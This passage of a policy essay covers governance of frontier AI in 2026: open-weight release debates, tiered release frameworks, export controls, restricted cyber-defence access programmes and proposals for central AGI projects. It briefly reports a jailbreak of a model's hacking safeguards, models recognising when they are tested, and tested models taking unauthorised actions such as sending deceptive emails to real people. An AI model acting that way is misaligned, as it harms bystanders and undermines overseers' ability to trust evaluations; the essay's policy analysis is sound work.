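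Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement on Anthropic's website. He agrees with much of the letter's economic case but disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defending a population takes years even when things go well, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed.

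Amodei and the signatories are mostly thinking of different harms. A software maker can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers, whereas a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. The signatories don't mention biology in their letter, and their case is weaker there than on software, though even a software repair protects only the hospitals that install it.

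Defenders also don't always need the weights. A hospital can search its own systems for flaws with a closed model, and the maker of that model can watch for people who use it to attack. Weights matter most to defenders who can't send their code to an outside company, or who fear that a provider will cut them off, as happened overnight to Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle whether a model's weights should be held back. Tests can show whether a model can plan an attack, but people will still have to estimate how quickly hospitals will install patches or governments will stockpile vaccines.

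### Amodei's alternatives to a ban

Amodei wrote his statement because American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use the models would not stop criminals, who probably operate outside legitimate American businesses. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes them, and says the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army.

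He proposes three other measures:

- The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter Chinese developers from distilling American models on an industrial scale. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the frontier but not past it.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

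Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, objects that these measures would badly weaken open models even without a ban. The objection has force because China makes most of the best open models, and its developers would have fewer chips to train on and would lose distillation, a cheap way of catching up. If distillation keeps them within months of the frontier, as Amodei believes, ending it would leave the world's open models further behind and Anthropic with less competition from them.

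But testing would apply equally to Anthropic's own models, and it would not cover small models. The other two measures would hurt users of open models less if developers elsewhere took over. To encourage this, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet targets for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Closed developers could also sell the right to distil their models. With both, the United States could restrict China's developers and still have strong open models, although its taxpayers would pay for models the world now gets from China for free.

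Amodei recognises a larger difficulty, which is that testing would have to be global, so China would have to agree. He thinks China might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would endanger it too.

### Evidence of harm

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). In it, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

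So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The trial is still good evidence that a chatbot of that period couldn't turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, probably because much of the difficulty lies in handling equipment and living cells. It didn't include trained biologists, who already have those skills and might gain more from advice.

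Models have improved a great deal since the trial. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so the best open models of late 2026 are stronger than anything the novices used. We can't tell from the trial how much help K3.1 Pro would give.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak of the safeguards against using it for hacking. By December, AISI had found that K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. If the government was right to worry in June, a dangerous hacking ability is now available without lasting safeguards.

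There is less evidence of actual damage. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, but warns against treating that as proof of safety. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which opposes restrictions, reports that hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to strip the safety controls from one open model, which shows intent but not success. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that people who call for limits on Chinese models usually offer "little to no supporting evidence". That is a fair description of the public record, but an attacker who runs a model privately leaves little evidence of which model they used.

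TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cites a jailbreak test in which a DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American comparison models answered 8%. The test measured how well DeepSeek guarded that version of its model. It didn't measure the effect of releasing the weights, because an attacker can also strip the safeguards from a carefully guarded open model.

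### Release by tested ability

If only some models are safe to publish, somebody has to identify them. Just Security recommends choosing how to release each model according to its own risks, and three groups have worked out how this might be done: Özcan and colleagues at a research centre in Brussels; Tse and colleagues from Concordia AI, an AI safety group, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models; and Toh and Jain, who wrote for an American foundation.

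| | Özcan and colleagues | Tse and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers, using thresholds and methods from government safety institutes | The developer, with outside audits of the strongest models | Independent bodies, which check the developer's evidence |
| What triggers limits | Passing a safety threshold that the institutes have yet to define | Crossing a warning line (yellow) or an unacceptable one (red), for example in hacking or biology | A high score on any one of four scales |
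| What follows | Downloads for approved researchers only, or use without access to the weights | Yellow: staged or restricted release. Red: no release | Middle tier: registration, and perhaps limited downloads. Top tier: no downloads |

Tse and colleagues give the most detail about testing. They want developers to retrain their own model to be as harmful as possible, as an attacker would, because some people will use versions more harmful than the one published. They also think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can add safeguards later. That level also depends on a society's defences, because a society with good computer security and checks on orders of synthetic DNA can tolerate more capable open models.

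Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly in this way in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then offered wider access through its API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluation. This gave defenders a head start, but Z.ai judged its own model and had helped to write the framework. A developer that depends on open releases for its reputation has a reason to find them safe. The framework also requires an overall judgement instead of a fixed score, so two honest developers could disagree about the same model.

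Toh and Jain take the decision away from developers. They would have independent bodies rate a system from 1 to 3 on its ability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the field it works in (*D*), and its purpose and safety record (*S*). The highest rating decides the tier:

*T* = max(*T*C, *T*A, *T*D, *T*S)

A small model that helps with homework rates 1 for ability, but if it can also act for days without supervision, it rates 3 for autonomy. That puts it in Tier 3, where nobody may download the weights. The rule is cautious because a low score on one scale can't offset a high score on another.

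The tier system works less well for weights than for finished products. A model's autonomy depends largely on the software around it, which users can add after they download a Tier 1 model. The same weights can also serve different purposes. A developer could offer one set of weights to schools as a Tier 1 system and to banks, for running trades, as a Tier 3 system. Publishing the weights of the school system would then also publish those of the trading system.

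Özcan and colleagues rely on safety institutes, which have the expertise but differ in their priorities. The British institute concentrates on frontier risks, while Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications. For models above the threshold, Özcan and colleagues suggest copying medical databases such as UK Biobank, which release sensitive data only to approved researchers. But one careless researcher could undo the whole restriction by leaking a model's weights, whereas a leaked medical file harms the people in it. It is safer to let researchers experiment on a model that stays on somebody else's computers. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

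All three proposals depend on tests that can miss things. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A model can also become more capable after release, when users give it better tools, and a developer who has published the weights can't then tighten the limits on its use.

A single developer can also defeat the rules by ignoring them. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek published the weights of a model with higher general scores at about the same time. Toh and Jain admit that some developers will publish whatever the rules say, and that weights leak. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

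### American plans for a ban

US officials have been considering action against Chinese models since 2025. Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that they discussed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and officially warning against their models. They also drafted an order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Objections about the effect on the market stopped these plans, but the release of K3 revived them.

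TechRepublic reported that no general ban was in force on July 28, and *Where the Weight Lies* (November 4, 2026) still discusses a ban as hypothetical. The government could probably stop Amazon or Microsoft from selling access to K3. It would have much more trouble finding a copy on a company's own servers, and a small model on a laptop would be nearly impossible to detect.

A ban would therefore mainly affect law-abiding businesses, as Amodei says. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedlin adds that Chinese models would keep spreading in other countries, where the United States would have less influence over their safety. He thinks the American and Chinese governments could more easily agree on standards if both had strong open models to regulate.

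### The limits of export controls

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so they could apply to an American developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model. A January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) concludes that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

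The US first applied export controls to AI models on June 12, 2026, and the models were closed. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the US. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In the meantime, as Lawfare points out, customers could turn to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the order with weights that anyone could download.

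The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a question from abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that controls on software and data have a much worse record than controls on physical goods. A customs officer can find a crate of chips, but a copy of a model can cross a border in seconds. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right points. Chips are the obvious point to control, because developers need them before there are any weights to publish.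 But chip controls slow every model a Chinese company trains, including the harmless ones.

### Weights and free speech

An American developer might also argue that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as a form of speech. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules violated the Constitution. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide again.

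Programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, which helped Bernstein's case. Nobody can read K3's 2.8 trillion weights that way, so a court might treat them as part of a machine. But researchers do study weights and publish them to share their work.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way. When American officials license speech, courts usually expect them to decide quickly, prove that a refusal is justified and allow a prompt appeal. A system that releases models according to their tested abilities could meet those conditions if the testers were ready in time. The conditions would be hard to reconcile with a ban on all open models, or with a secret letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

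### China's undecided policy

China can do more than the United States to limit the supply of open weights, because its companies publish most of the best ones. In July 2026, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the options included forbidding public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that he also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concludes that the government hadn't decided how to balance the two.

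China has good reasons to keep the models open. Cheung and Wang quote DeepSeek's founder as saying that China has only 5% of America's compute. When models are published, developers elsewhere can help improve them, and Chinese chipmakers can design chips for them. Chinese banks and ministries can also run them offline, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind, because it already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks it could act if open models became a serious hacking threat to China itself. Cheung and Wang expect a system of tiers. Chen Bing, a professor at Nankai University, has proposed one in which developers would only have to register basic models. Frontier models would go through a security review and be subject to export controls, and developers would normally not publish models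 that bear on national security.

In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. Within days, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them abroad, and said that AI companies could carry on "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now.

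The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but the controls would cover the transfer of the technology. The United States cut off online access to a closed model and did not restrict published weights. China's approach matches the risk better, because a provider can still monitor and stop people who use a model online. But it would let the government decide which models the rest of the world may own, and foreign users who built their work on Chinese weights would have no say.

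## Access for approved users only

Under restricted access, a developer keeps its weights private and offers a dangerous model only to users whom a company or government has approved. The developer first tests what the model can do. If the model is good at breaking into computers, for example, the developer gives access to a few organisations that maintain important software. It checks who they are and what they plan to do, and monitors their use. In a staged release, the developer lets in more people as the safeguards improve or the danger falls.

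Limiting access to approved users is meant to give defenders time. Suppose a gang and the company that maintains a hospital's records system get the same new model on Monday. The gang can attack on Tuesday, while the company may need two weeks to write a repair and the hospital may need longer to install it. If the company gets the model three months earlier, it can finish the repair before the gang starts looking for flaws. But people who wanted the model for harmless work have to wait too, so the delay is worthwhile only if defenders use the extra time.

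### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company instead set up a programme for defenders, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared them equally.

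In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations for which losing control of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

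OpenAI took a similar approach in May with a programme called Daybreak. Anyone could use its ordinary model, GPT-5.5. Security professionals could apply for a version with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI reserved a third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under controlled conditions.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

By May 22, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

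Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by May 22 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Experts checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
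| The maintainers repaired it | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, the projects contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and their maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. It was still early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

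Businesses that used Claude Security, a tool that then ran on a publicly available model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That figure may include minor flaws, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic thinks the businesses were faster largely because they were repairing their own code. Open-source software mainly lacked people to check and repair flaws, and a head start does little to solve that problem unless somebody pays for their time. Anthropic gave open-source security groups $4 million in cash, far less than the $100 million in credits.

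### The government steps in

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, developers can give the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic spying, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while companies had wanted 14, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

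A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued the directive barring use by foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to switch off both versions.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published two weeks later, explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration,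 including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

By that account, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but outside experts were sceptical of the directive too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

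On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI had planned to offer it to everyone, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

Both companies' models returned to general use fairly quickly. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30. By then the company had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while a Commerce Department centre tested Sol, according to Quartz (2026), and the administration had approved a broad launch by July 8.

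| Model | Restriction | Who could use it meanwhile | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 until the release of Fable 5, a safeguarded successor, on June 9 | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 9 weeks |
| Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | Nobody | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | June 12 until approved American organisations regained access on June 26 | Nobody | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 until the government approved a broad launch, by July 8 | About 20 customers | 12 days |

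### A voluntary system

On July 17, the news channel CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the companies had previously drawn up their own access lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, but now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

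No law required OpenAI to limit Sol to approved customers. But it agreed to do so two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models offline, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this threat made the system voluntary in name only. The think tank often opposes the administration, but some supporters of light regulation agree, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

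Thierer was responding to a framework that officials presented to leading AI companies on August 4 and then declined to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that neither condition is clearly defined. Companies can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which even their own staff would have limited access to it.

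The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This would spare their developers a delay, but some developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The review would also not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president on September 9 to publish the framework. By then the government had narrowed Gold Eagle, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

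### How more defenders got access

Meanwhile, the companies opened their programmes to many more users. On August 10, OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into two levels, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the system that screens requests to the general model for signs of hacking. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

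OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out requests involving advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with its normal safeguards and 2% with Blue approval, while GPT-5.6-Cyber did so 95% of the time with Red approval. Blue approval therefore gives a criminal very little extra help with these techniques, and OpenAI can save its strictest checks for Red. Individuals and organisations can both apply, but they have to prove their identity, make legal declarations about their work and accept monitoring. Since September, individuals have also needed a physical security key, so a thief can't use their account with just a password.

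In August, Anthropic began putting Mythos 5 inside security products to help defenders who never get direct access (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A hospital's security software might run the model in the background and give the hospital a list of suggested repairs. The hospital can't ask the model to write an attack, so Anthropic doesn't need to know as much about the hospital. This suits small organisations that would never get onto a list of 200 approved users. But a suggested repair also shows where the flaw is, so the provider still has to stop customers from scanning other people's software for targets.

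In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into one level of a three-level verification programme that any qualified security team can apply to join. It released the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on the same day. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes them as the same model with different safeguards and mentions a second programme for life scientists. The public no longer had to wait for the new model, but only approved users could use it for certain purposes.

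### The rules in December 2026

By December 2026, companies were still running most of the checks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that only vetted organisations can use the model, because it could do harm in biology as well as hacking. The June order remains the basis for government testing before release. After lifting the June controls, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

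On September 29, six companies signed an accord with the president that added commitments on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. These commitments don't settle who may use a model, and at most an auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for approving users.

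### Leicht's prediction

Leicht predicted in May that access to frontier AI would soon be scarce and selective, for three reasons. Developers wouldn't have enough chips to offer everyone their best models. They would also hold models back to prevent misuse and distillation. And once officials controlled access for security reasons, they would use that control to get their way on other matters, such as trade. He expected each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American companies, and then to businesses that had passed strict checks. Everyone else would get it months later, often inside a limited product such as a chatbot.

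He was right about the government, and within two months of his essay officials were approving OpenAI's customers one by one. But Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it stayed available after July 1. The shortage of chips also mattered less than he expected. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use because it worried about capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable. From July 20, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, for up to half of a subscriber's usage limit.

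Price is further evidence against him. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens in April, and Mythos 5.2 costs $40.

Leicht's prediction holds up better for particular uses. A lawyer or novelist can use Fable much as an approved organisation uses Mythos, but a security researcher or virologist without approval gets the limited product Leicht described. Access has become selective in the fields where models are most dangerous, and elsewhere it still depends mainly on money. This could change if classifiers couldn't separate a future model's dangerous uses from ordinary work.

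Leicht doesn't welcome the future he predicts. He wants governments to reduce the need for restrictions by strengthening computer security and screening orders for dangerous biological material. He also wants more data centres, and suggests American allies could offer to host some in return for guaranteed access.

### What the head start was worth

In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking after only 4 or 5 months. Defenders had a head start of roughly six months from the launch of Glasswing over anyone who relied on open models.

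Access was probably worth a lot to organisations that could repair their own software, such as Mozilla. The benefit to open-source projects depends on how many of the thousands of remaining flaws their maintainers repaired over the summer and autumn.

The government's 30-day review period is harder to justify on these grounds. In December, the best closed models were about three months ahead of the best open ones, so a full review would use up a third of that lead before any private defender had the model. Shorter reviews use up less of it, and officials can spend the time testing safeguards that will protect the public later. But reviewing only closed models also makes it easier for open developers to catch up.

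Approving users also doesn't control what the model does. In July, AISI, the British government's testing institute, gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for hacking tests and turned off some of their safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. This happened even though AISI is a highly trustworthy user. Companies that remove safeguards for approved defenders therefore need to monitor their models as well as their customers.

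### Companies left off the list

The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners. A start-up that competed with them had to use a weaker model. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also launch partners, supply Anthropic with computing power and resell its models, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to please them.

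Any sensible list would have included those three, because so many people depend on their software. Choosing partners by how many people an attack would affect is a reasonable way to prevent the most harm when places are few. But it favours companies that are already large, and Anthropic itself thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. The unfairness matters less if the list is short-lived, because a start-up can survive two months with a weaker model more easily than two years. The October programme at least lets start-ups apply.

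Some of the president's allies think restrictions do too much harm. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the country was abandoning the strategy of winning the AI race by encouraging innovation (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Sudden restrictions also make customers doubt that they can rely on American models. The research firm Gartner noted that June was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)).

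### Political use of the list

A government that chooses the first users can favour its friends. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened, but outsiders can't check while the list of approved users and the criteria are secret.

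The June directive easily aroused suspicion in Anthropic's case, because the company had been fighting the Pentagon in court since trying to limit military use of its models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the directive may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the government had published its reasons, that would have helped people judge whether the directive was legitimate.

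Leicht points out a less obvious conflict of interest. Spy agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them against other countries. An agency that sees a new model first can learn which of those flaws the model is about to expose, and use them before anyone repairs them. The June order gives the NSA's director a central role and gives the government access before other defenders. It also creates a centre to coordinate repairs, which works against keeping flaws secret, but the NSA helps to set up that centre too.

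Someone left off the list has little recourse. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a small security company can't use it to demand reasons or an appeal. A fairer system would publish the criteria, give each rejected applicant a reason and let a different official review the decision. The criteria could be public even though some details of approved users' work would have to stay secret.

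### When a government may block a model

In June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States could now stop a frontier model but hadn't settled who should make that decision or on what evidence. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started work on a shared scale for judging jailbreaks. It would rate each method on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. Companies would know what to expect if the government announced in advance what score would justify action, but those drafting the scale have an interest in setting that score high.

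Two days before the directive, Anthropic had proposed that Congress give the government legal power to block dangerous models. Quartz reports that the proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. Training Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. Independent testers would look for four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development.

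Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. A company's staff can misuse a model before its release, and thieves can steal it, so a check just before launch may come too late. A check at that point also pressures officials to decide quickly while customers wait.

Members of Congress have also proposed bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would give the job to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, prefers a civilian agency to the national security agencies because the public can question it. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that he discloses the decision, the company can challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress can overrule him.

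Anthropic seems to want tighter limits on the government than its June proposal implied. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

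Requiring a court's approval would protect companies from a directive like June's, which would probably have failed this test if other models could do the same things. But "imminent" may be too strict. A model that made an engineered pandemic likely within three years would be extremely dangerous, even if nobody was planning an attack on the day of the hearing. The court would do better to weigh how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

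A hearing also takes time, but the government could block a closed model first and justify the block afterwards, because the company can switch the model back on. If each block expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the government would have had to justify blocking Fable 5 or let it return five days sooner than it did. With open weights, the hearing would have to come before publication.

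## A single central project or public ownership

Even when a government can block a model's release, the company still decides what to build next and whom to sell it to. Some people want governments to take over those decisions too, either by owning the companies or by replacing them with one central project. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person. Supporters argue that if companies are about to build something that powerful, a commercial race is a reckless way to do it, and the gains shouldn't go mainly to a few shareholders.

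### Four central designs and an alternative

The most familiar design is a national project, in which a government takes over the leading companies or sets up its own laboratory. The United States did the latter in the Second World War with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Allies would have a strong reason to join because members would get access to the advanced chips that large models need.

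Other proposals copy CERN, the European physics laboratory. A "CERN for AI" would build models for its member states, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from building them.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Member countries would require cloud companies to refuse larger training runs, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, to be lowered as training became more efficient. Training Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about six times that much, so Switzerland couldn't legally have built it under that limit.

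Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would instead keep private companies and spread their ownership around the world.

| Design | Who owns the model | Who decides on its use | How the public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | That government | Services, access or dividends, mainly for its own citizens |
| Allied project | Governments and companies | The members, led by the United States | Access for member countries |
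| CERN-style laboratory | Member states | A council of member states | Shared research, and any access the council grants |
| MAGIC | Member states | The consortium | Scientific discoveries first, then a share of the economic gains |
| Open global investment | Private and public shareholders worldwide | Company boards, within government rules | Returns to shareholders, and taxes for everyone else |

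Choosing an owner doesn't settle who gets to use the finished model. Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium's members to share the benefits equitably, and expect the first benefits to be discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. But every use of a general-purpose model takes scarce compute, so the consortium would still have to decide how to ration access.

### Shares for the world

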